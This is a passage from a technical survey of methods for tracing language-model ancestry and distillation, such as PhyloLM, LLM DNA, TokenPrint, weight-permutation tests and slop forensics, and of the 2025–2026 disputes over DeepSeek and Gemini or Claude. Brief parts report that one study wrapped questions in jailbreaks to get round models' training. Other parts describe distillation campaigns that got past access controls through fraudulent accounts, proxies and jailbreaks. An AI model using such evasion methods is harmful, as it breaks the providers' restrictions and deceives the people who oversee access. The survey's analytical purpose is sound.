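The three highest correlations are each between two versions of the same developer's model. The next highest is between Mistral-7B v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, which come from different companies. It exceeds the correlation between Mistral-7B v0.2 and Zephyr-7B, even though Zephyr-7B descends from Mistral 7B. The correlation between the two Qwen models is close to the average. A high residual correlation is therefore a good reason to investigate whether two models share an origin, but it does not prove that they do, and a low correlation does not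 rule out a shared origin.

Ali's results don't rule out shared gaps in knowledge either. Ali simulated a second skill that affected 125 of the 391 questions, all from science and technical subjects. The test detected it 91% of the time when it was as strong as the main skill, but only 20% of the time when it was half as strong. The test also has little power to detect small clusters of questions. Ali chose many of the analyses, including the removals of Llama-3.2-1B and the near-duplicate models, after seeing earlier results. All the 24-model results come from the same 500 questions.

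Disagreement between models can still be a sign of an error, whatever causes it. Ali scored each of Qwen2.5-7B's answers by how many of two larger models from other families agreed with it. A correct answer had a 77% chance of scoring above a wrong one, counting ties as half, compared with 65% when the score came from 100 repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B itself. The gain persisted when Ali measured agreement in the other option orders, so letter preference did not explain it. But it depended on which larger models were used. The average over all possible pairs was 67%, not significantly better than Qwen2.5-7B's own answers. For Phi-3-mini, the two larger models did no better than its own repeated answers.

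## PhyloLM and family trees built from short completions

Related models are hard to tell from unrelated ones on multiple-choice tests because these give models far fewer ways to differ than free text does. PhyloLM, a method that Yax and colleagues first posted in 2024, compares models by the first four characters they add to an unfinished piece of text. Its formulas come from population genetics, in which biologists judge how closely two populations are related by comparing how often each gene variant occurs in them.

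### From completions to distances

In this analogy, each model is a population, each prompt is a gene, and each distinct completion is an allele, or variant, of that gene. Yax and colleagues took one set of prompts from mathematical web pages and another from solutions to programming exercises, cutting each text off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character. A prompt is useful if different models complete it somewhat differently. "May the force be with" would be useless because every model adds "you". A prompt that no two models ever complete the same way would also be useless.

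Each model completes each prompt 32 times, with enough randomness that the completions vary. PhyloLM compares characters rather than tokens because models divide text into tokens differently. One model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den", but the first four characters are "Bide" either way. With 128 prompts, each model produces 4,096 short completions, which takes about a tenth as many tokens as running the MMLU test. Yax and colleagues chose these numbers after trials on five small OpenAI models, in which similarity scores varied by about 0.04 from one set of prompts to another.

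The similarity formula is named after the geneticist Masatoshi Nei. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of two models' completions that begin with a given four characters:

similarity = sum of p₁ × p₂ / √(sum of p₁² × sum of p₂²)

All three sums run over every completion of every prompt. The result is 0 if the models never give the same completion and 1 if their shares are identical.

Suppose two models complete "Thank you for visiting nature" 32 times each, with these made-up results:

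| First four characters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| tour | 24 (0.75) | 16 (0.50) |
| gift | 8 (0.25) | 8 (0.25) |
| .com | 0 | 8 (0.25) |

The numerator is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. The sum of squares is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, so the similarity is 0.4375 / √(0.625 × 0.375), or 0.90. PhyloLM takes the negative logarithm of the similarity as the distance, which here is 0.10.

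The score for several prompts is not the average of their separate scores. Suppose that on a second prompt A always gives one completion and B always gives another. The numerator stays at 0.4375, but each sum of squares grows by 1, so the similarity falls to 0.29 and the distance rises to 1.23. Averaging the two separate scores would give a similarity of 0.45. Prompts on which each model's completions are consistent therefore count for more than prompts on which they vary.

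Small samples also make models look less alike than they are. If two random completions from a model match half the time, two separate sets of 32 completions from that model will score about 0.97. If they match only a tenth of the time, the score will be about 0.78. With one completion per prompt, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.1. In trials by Yax and colleagues, too few completions made every model look different from every other.

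### Drawing the tree

PhyloLM draws its tree by neighbour joining. This rule doesn't simply join the two closest models, because a model that has changed a great deal may be further from its sibling than the sibling is from a stranger. For each pair among n models, it calculates:

score = (n − 2) × distance between the two − sum of the first model's distances − sum of the second model's distances

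It joins the pair of models with the lowest score at a branching point, works out the distances from that point to the remaining models, and repeats.

Suppose one developer makes models A and B from the same base, and another makes C and D from a different base. A and C receive little further training, while B and D receive a lot. The distance is 0.3 between A and C, 0.5 between A and B and between C and D, 0.6 between A and D and between B and C, and 0.9 between B and D. The averaging rule from the opening section would first join A to C, the closest pair. Under neighbour joining, A and C score 2 × 0.3 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −2.2, while A and B score 2 × 0.5 − 1.4 − 2.0 = −2.4. Because the lower score wins, neighbour joining correctly joins A to B, which share a base.

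Further training had a similar effect in Yax and colleagues' data. On the code prompts, Falcon-7B was farther from its instruction-tuned version than from Falcon-40B, which the same developer had trained from scratch.

Neighbour joining produces a tree without a root. The tree shows which models group together but not which point is oldest, so someone has to choose a root afterwards.

### How well the trees match known histories

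Yax and colleagues first tested the method on five models whose developers had disclosed how they descended from Mistral 7B. TenyxChat and MedChat come from OpenChat 3.5, NeuralHermes and H4rmoniousAnthea come from OpenHermes 2.5, and DocsGPT comes from Zephyr 7B Beta. Yax and colleagues left out the intermediate models, so every model tested belonged at the tip of a branch. The tree had the right shape on both the maths and the code prompts. On the code prompts, however, the plotting program put the root at the wrong ancestor, which would give a false order of descent, so they drew their other trees without roots.

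This is a small test. Five models can form only 15 different unrooted trees, so a random tree would be right one time in 15.

The full study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Most families formed clusters, and the Llama models also separated by version and size. On the maths prompts, early GPT-3 models were mixed in with OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models. The opening section described the overlap in this group's Common Crawl data. On the code prompts, Pythia had its own branch, while OPT, GPT-3 and some Falcon models still overlapped. The choice of prompts can therefore change which families look related.

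Relationships among the closed models are harder to check. Anthropic's Claude 3 models, for example, were close to Google's Gemini models on the code prompts but not on the maths prompts. Yax and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar code data or text generated by another model. The distances fit either explanation, but they could also arise if the two developers taught their models similar coding conventions.

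PhyloLM also predicted how well models would do on benchmarks. Yax and colleagues trained a statistical model on the similarities and test scores of all but one model family, then predicted the scores of the remaining family. Across six benchmarks and both sets of prompts, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.43 to 0.88. This helps estimate a new model's ability without running the benchmarks, but it complicates the use of the distances as evidence of descent. If the distances can predict ability in families the statistical model wasn't trained on, two unrelated models may be close partly because they are equally capable. The result also doesn't show whether close models make the same mistakes.

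### A larger test of relatedness

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared whole responses instead of four characters. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and used another program to turn each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They joined each model's lists and compressed the result to 128 numbers, which they call the model's DNA.

The LLM DNA paper tested its method on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs treated as unrelated. It trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The measure was AUC, the chance that a related pair gets a higher score than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. LLM DNA scored between 0.979 and 0.992, depending on the program that encoded the responses. A classifier based on PhyloLM distances scored 0.788, and a rule that called two models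 related whenever they came from the same organisation scored 0.606.

These results are strong, but they cover an easy version of the problem. Two models drawn at random from the 305 usually come from different families, so the classifier rarely had to tell a parent from a sibling or cousin. Each test set also held only about 33 pairs.

The classifier sometimes labeled pairs as related when Hugging Face listed no relationship between them. Wu and colleagues give 15 examples and argue that many such cases come from gaps in the website's records. Nine of the 15 pair one Qwen model with another, which makes a family connection plausible but doesn't mean that one descends from the other. Three pair models built on different developers' bases, including Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Without other evidence, those three look more like classifier errors than real relationships missing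 from the records.

Wu and colleagues also drew a tree by neighbour joining and placed its root at the midpoint of the longest path between two models. This method is right only if the models at both ends have changed equally since they split. The tree runs from older designs such as Flan-T5 to newer ones such as Llama and Qwen, which matches history, but that direction depends on where the root is placed. They also interpret longer branches as faster evolution and conclude that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama, but if families do change at different speeds, the midpoint is an unreliable root.

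Branch length is a poor measure of how much training separates two models. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on just 10 maths examples, its DNA moved by 0.69, compared with 0.80 when they trained it on 10,000. Some of the first shift may be noise, because the model's outputs were partly random and would have differed on a second run even without training.

Geneticists take the logarithm of Nei's similarity because, if mutations arise at a steady rate and each creates a new variant, the resulting distance grows in proportion to time. Language models don't change this way, because developers can push unrelated models towards the same phrases and brief training can change many outputs at once.

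### Ancestors among the living

Many models in the full trees are ancestors of others, a problem that the five-model test avoided. Neighbour joining puts an ancestor at the tip of a branch, as the opening section explained for Mistral 7B. With perfect distances, that branch would have zero length, which would help identify the ancestor. But sampling noise lengthens it, and a model with typical outputs may also get a short branch because it is fairly close to every other model. A short branch is therefore weak evidence that a model is the ancestor of its neighbours.

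A descendant can also lose most of its resemblance to its parent. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was unlike nearly every other model in the PhyloLM matrix, even though its developer made it from Qwen1.5-0.5B. Yax and colleagues suggest that further training made this very small model forget much of what it had learned.

### Shared data can look like shared descent

The mixed branch of OPT, Pythia and Falcon models suggested that models might look related because they share training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect using models with documented histories. They gave each model 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded the 20 tokens it ranked most likely to come next. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. For most of their analysis, they took these lists from a layer just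 before the model's output, which requires access to its weights.

Two lists can overlap because both models often rank common words highly. To estimate how much overlap this causes, the researchers compared one model's list for one statement with the other model's list for a different statement. They called this overlap a mismatched-probe null and subtracted it from the overlap for the same statement to get the excess. The null ranged from about 0.03 for pairs of Llama models to 0.13 for pairs of Qwen2.5 or Pythia models, so raw scores would have made models in some families look more alike than models in others for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

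| How the two models are related | Excess | Raw overlap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, but with separate weights | 0.35 | 0.48 | 3 |
| Further-trained model and its base | 0.33 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 0.28 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 30 |
| No known link | 0.17 | 0.22 | 418 |

Models that shared training data but no weights were as similar as models that shared weights. The three same-data pairs were all Pythia models, which also share a developer and a training recipe, but the same pattern appeared outside that family. Pythia, RWKV and Cerebras-GPT models were all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. RWKV models use a different kind of network from Pythia, and Cerebras-GPT was built by another company with a different token vocabulary. At the output itself, Pythia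 models had an average excess of 0.43 with one another, 0.43 with RWKV models and 0.35 with Cerebras-GPT, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

The comparison with further-trained models is uneven, however, because the three in the table changed much more than they would have under ordinary instruction tuning. All three are distillations that DeepSeek made by training Qwen or Llama models on text from its R1 model. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version had a raw overlap of 0.81, while Pythia models trained on the same data reached only about 0.5. A very high score is therefore better evidence of shared weights than a moderate one, which could come from either shared weights or shared training data.

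The null doesn't remove the effect of shared data or knowledge. Two models that both expect "Paris" after "The capital of France is" will overlap on that prompt but not on a different one, so the match counts as excess over the null. This may be one reason even unrelated models scored above zero.

### Models with more than one parent

A family tree gives each model a single line of descent, so it leaves out some connections when a model has more than one parent. A distilled model may take its weights from one model and much of its behaviour from another. Developers also merge models by combining their weights, which gives the merged model two or more parents.

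TokenPrint compared models including two DeepSeek distillations, one made from Qwen2.5-14B and the other from Qwen2.5-32B. The 14B distillation was closest to the 32B one, with an overlap of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for its own base, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers tried to find the bases of five such distillations among 33 candidates. The true base was in the top two every time but came first only once. This kind of ranking always puts some candidate first, even if the true base is missing. When the researchers removed the true base, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases.

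Neighbour joining draws a tree from any distance matrix, whether or not the distances fit one. A simple check uses four models, which can form two pairs in three ways. Each way gives a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. If the distances fit a tree, the two largest of the three sums are equal.

Suppose a Qwen model and a Llama model are 0.6 apart, and each has a descendant 0.3 away from it. If the descendants have changed independently, they are 1.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from the other's parent. The four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the two distances within each split gives 0.6, 1.8 and 1.8. A tree fits because the two largest sums are equal. If both descendants were instead trained on the same teacher model's outputs, they might be only 0.8 apart, with the other distances unchanged. The sums would then be 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8,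 and no tree would fit. Real distances contain noise, so an analyst would need to check whether the gap between the two largest sums is larger than repeated sampling would produce. Trees based on other features, such as the words a model overuses, need the same check.

### The same model under different conditions

These methods all require differences in output to come from the models, but PhyloLM can end up comparing completions of different prompts because chat services add extra markers, known as a chat template, to each prompt. Yax and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, when it continued a text directly, was not close to the same model accessed through the company's chat service. In a tree of all their models, the chat models were grouped on one branch, so the tree separated models by how the researchers had accessed them as well as by family.

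Templates matter less when researchers control them. In the LLM DNA study, removing the templates from instruction-tuned models raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is less than the variation of about 5 points between repeated runs. Researchers studying closed chat services usually can't remove the template.

They usually can't remove the system prompt either, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, often without showing it to the user. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 responses from four model families on eight benchmarks for *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* They compared an original system prompt with a paraphrase of it and with a prompt for a different task in the same field. Averaged over seven of the benchmarks, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in how similar the responses were.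 It explained only 1.7% on MMLU, where most questions have a standard answer, but 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that models solve step by step.

Chen and colleagues' method for detecting stolen system prompts recognised a paraphrased prompt with an AUC of 0.876 when both services used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. In lineage studies, two unrelated models may therefore look more alike because their operators gave them similar instructions. The 24.4% probably overstates the effect of ordinary differences between chat services, since one of the three prompts set a different task. But on MNLI, where responses are short, adding just one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance.

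Sampling settings have a similar effect. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, lowered models' temperature, the setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a model's responses by an average of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average distance between two models in the same family was 0.943. A change in temperature can therefore look as large as a difference between models in the same family.

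DistDNA deals with this by comparing distributions of responses instead of single responses. Each model answers each prompt several times, and a program encodes the meaning of every response. The squared distance between two models on a prompt is:

distance² = average similarity within A's responses + average similarity within B's responses − 2 × average similarity between A's and B's responses

The method averages this over all prompts. It stores several sets of responses for each known model, collected at different settings, and labels an unknown model as the known model with the nearest set.

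Hu and colleagues tested the method on 115 models at 36 combinations of settings. It identified the right model 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for LLM DNA and less than 1% for random guessing. Both methods used four responses per prompt, so the gain didn't come from repeated sampling alone. Comparing full distributions contributed little to the gain, since a version that used only each model's average response to each prompt reached 80.4%.

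This test measured whether the method could recognise a known model, not whether it could find an unknown model's ancestors. It also assumed that the right answer was among the 115 models. When Hu and colleagues set a distance threshold that rejected about 5% of known models, it still accepted 83.5% of models not in the reference set. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. Hu and colleagues warn that claims about theft or ancestry need corroborating evidence.

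### Testing the weights

If both models' weights are available, researchers can test for shared descent more directly. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) start from the null hypothesis that two models began training from separate sets of random weights. They calculate how likely the models' weights would be to be at least as similar as observed if that hypothesis were true.

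The idea relies on the units in a neural network layer having no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble any other unit there. But if one model is a further-trained copy of the other, units in the same position will usually still resemble each other.

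A researcher can make 999 shuffled copies of one model and compare each with the other model. If the real pair is more similar than all 999 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues get exact p-values this way, provided that their assumptions about the models' design and training hold.

The tests covered all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. They still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training. Exact p-values also help when there are many pairs, because an analyst can set a stricter threshold to prevent false alarms. If all 210 pairs had been independent, a threshold of 0.05 would have produced about 10 false alarms.

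These p-values are valid whatever data the models learned from. Two models trained separately on the same text may give very similar outputs, but their units will still be in unrelated orders. Methods that compare outputs can't use this evidence, because shuffling the units leaves every output unchanged.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require running either model. The test compares the lists of numbers that the two models store for the tokens they share. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's numbers with the other's, then calculates how likely a match that simple would be by chance. It classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models, although two earlier methods had exceeded 99% accuracy. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that someone could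 disguise copied weights in ways the test would miss.

A positive result on these tests means that two models share weights from some common source. It doesn't show which model came first, since two descendants of the same base would also test positive. The tests also can't detect every kind of lineage. If a developer trains a student from random weights entirely on another model's outputs, the two models' weights will be independent, so looking for that link requires comparing their outputs.

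## The claim that DeepSeek trained on Gemini's outputs

In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update of its reasoning model R1. Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench tests for language models, compared the words and phrases that R1-0528 and other models overused. The original R1 had resembled OpenAI's models, but the update resembled Google's Gemini models. According to the blog post *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry*, Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini for generating training text.

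### From stories to a tree

Paech calls overused language "slop". The program behind the comparison, Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* (2025), sends every model the same creative writing prompts and collects about 100 stories from each. It removes numbers and very common words, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper", and then finds the words and short phrases that each model repeats unusually often. For each model, a row of ones and zeros records which terms are on its list of most overused terms.

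PHYLIP, a program biologists use to compare DNA, builds a tree from these rows. It uses parsimony, which means choosing the tree that requires the fewest changes to produce the data. If PHYLIP isn't available, the toolkit uses hierarchical clustering instead.

Suppose we want to place the old R1, the new R1, a GPT model and a Gemini model on a tree, and that ten phrases each appear on the lists of exactly two of them. Six phrases separate the new R1 and Gemini from the old R1 and GPT. Three separate the two R1 models from the other two, and one separates the new R1 and GPT from the old R1 and Gemini. A phrase needs one change on a tree that groups the models into the same two pairs as the phrase does, and two changes on any other tree.

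| Tree | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| New R1 with Gemini, old R1 with GPT | 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14 |
| New R1 with old R1, Gemini with GPT | 3 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 17 |
| New R1 with GPT, old R1 with Gemini | 1 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 |

The most parsimonious tree has 14 changes and places the new R1 beside Gemini, away from the model it updates. It doesn't show the three phrases that link the two R1 models because, like the trees in the previous section, it can show only one set of groupings.

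*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method. It divides how often a model uses a term by how often people use it. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. Each model's profile contains its 120 most overused words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases. A term must appear in responses to at least three prompts, which excludes a character's name that the model repeats in only one story. This version compares the terms' ranks instead of just their presence, and groups the profiles by hierarchical clustering. Profiles from the same model family clustered together.

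### How much overlap is normal

Neither version subtracts the overlap that unrelated models would show, and that overlap is large. Among the 67 models that Paech and colleagues compared, 66 had "flickered" on their lists and 46 had "voice barely whisper". Two of the models share, on average, between 11 and 12 of the 20 most widespread words, as calculated from the percentages given for those words. Parsimony partly deals with this, since a word on every list, or on all but one, needs the same number of changes on every tree, so it doesn't affect which tree is chosen.

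Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompts. About three quarters of the lists included "containment" and "addendum", which would be odd words to overuse in ordinary fiction. If some prompts called for stories in the form of official reports, every model would use such words more than people generally do, whatever its origins.

A developer can also change a model's profile deliberately. Paech and colleagues retrained Gemma 3 12B to avoid its overused terms, and in their tree the retrained model was closer to human authors than any other model they tested. Its position reflected this brief retraining more than the origin of its weights, so a distilled model could lose its resemblance to its teacher in the same way.

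### What the shift supports

A change between two versions of one company's model is better evidence than a single high similarity score. The prompts and the habits that nearly all models share affect both versions, so they can't easily explain why one is near OpenAI's models and the other near Gemini. Unless the shift came from sampling a limited number of stories, something in DeepSeek's training changed. Training on Gemini's outputs would explain the shift, but so would several other changes.

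The new version could have learned Gemini's phrases from web pages written with Gemini, without anyone at DeepSeek querying the model. This explains a gradual resemblance better than a shift within four months. If DeepSeek built both versions on the same base model, the new resemblance would also have to come from web text added in later training.

DeepSeek and Google may also have bought writing samples from the same suppliers or used the same public datasets. Shared data caused the unrelated OPT, Pythia and Falcon models to be grouped together in the trees of Yax and colleagues, and it could have the same effect on DeepSeek and Gemini.

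DeepSeek might instead have trained on text from a third model that had learned from Gemini. This would be distillation, but DeepSeek might not have known about the link. Finally, the two companies may have rewarded similar writing when they trained their models on people's preferences.

The claimed switch from OpenAI to Gemini also depends on the earlier link to OpenAI, which was itself inferred from similarity. Paech's comparison makes direct use of Gemini plausible, but it doesn't show how much more likely that is than the alternatives. Estimating that would require knowing how often the method finds the right teacher when the teacher is known, which is the kind of test the next section describes.

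In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, a review of reactions to the update, Mowshowitz (2025) notes that DeepSeek had explicitly denied distilling other companies' models for the original R1, but does not consider the denial reliable. A commentator called Teortaxes considered the new claim sound because Gemini's reasoning had been openly visible, so DeepSeek could have collected it. Teortaxes thought training on it probably explained some but not all of the model's improvement. Another commentator, Gallabytes, thought distillation likely because the model's outputs had moved from resembling GPT-4o's to resembling Gemini's. This is the same kind of evidence as Paech's, so it adds little support for the claim.

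Users noticed different resemblances in R1-0528: one called xjdr thought it had a distinct Gemini 2.5 Pro flavour, while another called Cabinet was reminded of GPT-4o, especially on DeepSeek's own website. These impressions came from different uses of the model, and Paech's profiles came only from creative writing. The model a chatbot sounds like can vary with the task, for example Gemini in stories but GPT-4o in conversation.

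### Scoring distillation against GPT-4o

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to score many models on how much their developers had relied on distillation. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the reference. They took prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and sampled 1,000 from each of two larger collections, one of maths problems and one of ChatGPT conversations. A language model then compared every answer with GPT-4o's, rating style, logical structure and content from 0 to 2 and overall similarity from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

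Lee and colleagues also calculated how much the answers overlapped in two-word sequences.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (1–5) | Two-word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.141 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.164 |
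| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

Lee and colleagues combined these scores with a test of models' outputs about their own identity, and concluded that most well-known models show high "distillation degrees". They named Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

DeepSeek-V3 is near the top on the judged score, but on two-word overlap it is close to Doubao and Llama and below Mistral. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on GPT-generated text, has the highest two-word overlap in the table but a lower judged score than DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models, whose reliance on GPT is only suspected.

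To check the judged score, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the evaluation data and scored it after each of three passes. Its score on Arena-Hard rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. So training on a model's answers raises similarity to that model, at least on the same prompts. The check doesn't show that a model with a high score must have had such training.

Their own results suggest that it need not. On the maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.310, almost the same as the 4.312 of the earlier version of GPT-4o, although Gemini is one of the exceptions. Phi-4 and both Qwen models scored higher than that version of GPT-4o. A maths problem often has one right answer and a few sensible ways to reach it, so capable models will resemble one another without any copying.

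The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 make a better test because their teacher is known. When Lee and colleagues used R1 as the reference on the maths problems, six of these models scored between 3.24 and 3.78. Claude scored 4.11 against GPT-4o on the same kind of problems, yet they treat Claude as a model with little distillation. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the references differ, and for the same reason a score against one reference can't serve as a general measure of distillation.

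The largest Llama student scored 3.78 against R1, its stated teacher, and 3.76 against OpenAI's o1-preview, so the score barely distinguished between the two. R1 scored 4.68 against o1-preview, higher than the 4.50 for OpenAI's own o1.

With GPT-4o as the only reference, a model trained entirely on Claude's outputs might look independent, because Claude's answers are unlike GPT-4o's. The low scores for Claude, Doubao and Gemini therefore show only that they differed from GPT-4o on these prompts. Lee and colleagues also used other models as references in a smaller analysis with 100 prompts from each collection. Claude, Doubao and Llama again scored low, but a model with an unusual style would score low against every reference, whether or not its developers had used distillation.

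### Models that name another company as their maker

In the identity test, Lee and colleagues looked for replies that named the wrong maker for a model. They began with 50 questions, such as which company had developed the model, and used a program to wrap them in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. GPT-4o mini marked the replies. Under the strict marking rule, a reply counted only if it linked the model to OpenAI, Anthropic, GPT or Claude. A reply that identified the model as Gemini would not have counted, so the strict scores have no bearing on Paech's claim.

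DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max each slipped in 25% of attempts, and R1 in 29%. Nearly a third of Qwen-Max's slips involved Claude, which a comparison with GPT-4o alone could not have revealed. Some of the jailbreaks asked for role-play, and a model playing ChatGPT may say that OpenAI made it. When Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand, they confirmed at least 96% of the slips marked under the strict rule, so marking errors can't account for most of the slips.

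Instruction-tuned models slipped far less often than their base versions. The rate fell from 21% to zero for Qwen2.5 72B and from 29% to 8% for Llama 3.1 70B. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled. But developers make the tuned version by training the base version further, so it inherits any distillation in the base. The tuned models had more likely learned their own names. Phi-4 was trained on GPT text, yet it usually named Microsoft, sometimes with OpenAI as a partner. A model that never slips may therefore still be distilled.

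Experiments in 2026 tested whether ordinary answers can change the name a model gives. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several chatbots and from people, and removed any that mentioned AI companies or models. They then trained open models on each set and asked them who they were. These are the results for OLMo 3 32B, a base model:

| Training answers | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
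|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| From GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |

The model probably inferred its name from its new style. Its original training text contained many chatbot conversations, so it had already learned to associate Claude's style with the name "Claude". When the researchers rewrote the Claude answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three models they tested and fell by about half in the third.

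A developer who removes every mention of a teacher's name can therefore still end up with a student that calls itself by that name. But the name is much better evidence of who the teacher was in some cases than in others. In this experiment, OLMo 3 was 19 times as likely to call itself Claude after training on Claude's answers as after training on people's answers. It was only 1.5 times as likely to call itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers, because it often called itself GPT even after training on people's answers. These ratios come from one training run per set, and the ratio for Claude would be lower for a model whose web data contained more of Claude's writing.

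Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro had little effect on what OLMo 3 called itself, although it led some newer base models to call themselves Gemini. R1-0528 could therefore have learned from Gemini without ever using its name. Style seems to be what makes a model call itself by another model's name, so that mistake and a similar word profile aren't independent pieces of evidence. Web text or a shared dataset that gave a model Claude's style could produce both.

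### Account records in the 2026 accusations

Later accusations rest on a different kind of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic linked the accounts to each company.

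| Company | Exchanges | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also used IP addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. None of this evidence requires comparing Claude's outputs with those of the accused companies' models.

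Such records can identify who collected the outputs, which a similarity score can't. They are weaker evidence of training, because a company can collect text and never train on it. But some uses would leave little trace in a student's wording. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a model trained on those grades could improve without picking up Claude's phrases. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its attribution because it published totals and descriptions but not the logs.

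According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month, and Google cited one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In April a White House memo accused groups, most of them based in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). These accounts also concern access to the models.

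In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Its summary describes requests sent through cloud providers, resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", as well as premium subscriptions shared among developers. Neither the summary nor the section on DeepSeek cites a comparison of outputs or presents the records behind the allegations.

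The advisory bears on Paech's claim because it lists preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before Gemini 2.5 existed, so if the agencies are right, DeepSeek must have used Gemini 2.5 for a later version, possibly R1-0528. But the list also includes Grok 4 and several GPT and Claude models, so it describes a mixture of sources rather than a switch from OpenAI to Google. The dates are also inconsistent, since the agencies say this activity ran until mid-2025 but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September.

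The accusers don't object to distillation as such. Anthropic and the three agencies call it legitimate, and Anthropic adds that it is widely used and that leading companies distil their own models into smaller ones. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Fraser Paine, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended distillation as a cheap way to get data that large companies pay hundreds of millions of dollars for.

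The dispute is therefore largely about permission, including whether companies used false accounts, broke the terms of service or evaded regional restrictions. Account records can help settle those questions. A student model trained with the permission of the teacher's owner would resemble the teacher just as much as one trained through fraudulent accounts, so output similarity can't settle them.

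## Tracing a distilled model to its teacher from its text

Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm or refute Paech's inference about R1-0528 and Gemini, because DeepSeek has not documented a teacher for that model. The six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 do have a documented teacher, and other groups have since trained some of them further. Researchers can use these models to test how often a method picks the right teacher from a pool of candidates. Weight-based tests can't identify R1 as the teacher, because the distilled models were trained on its text and did not inherit its weights.

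### Comparing a student with its earlier self

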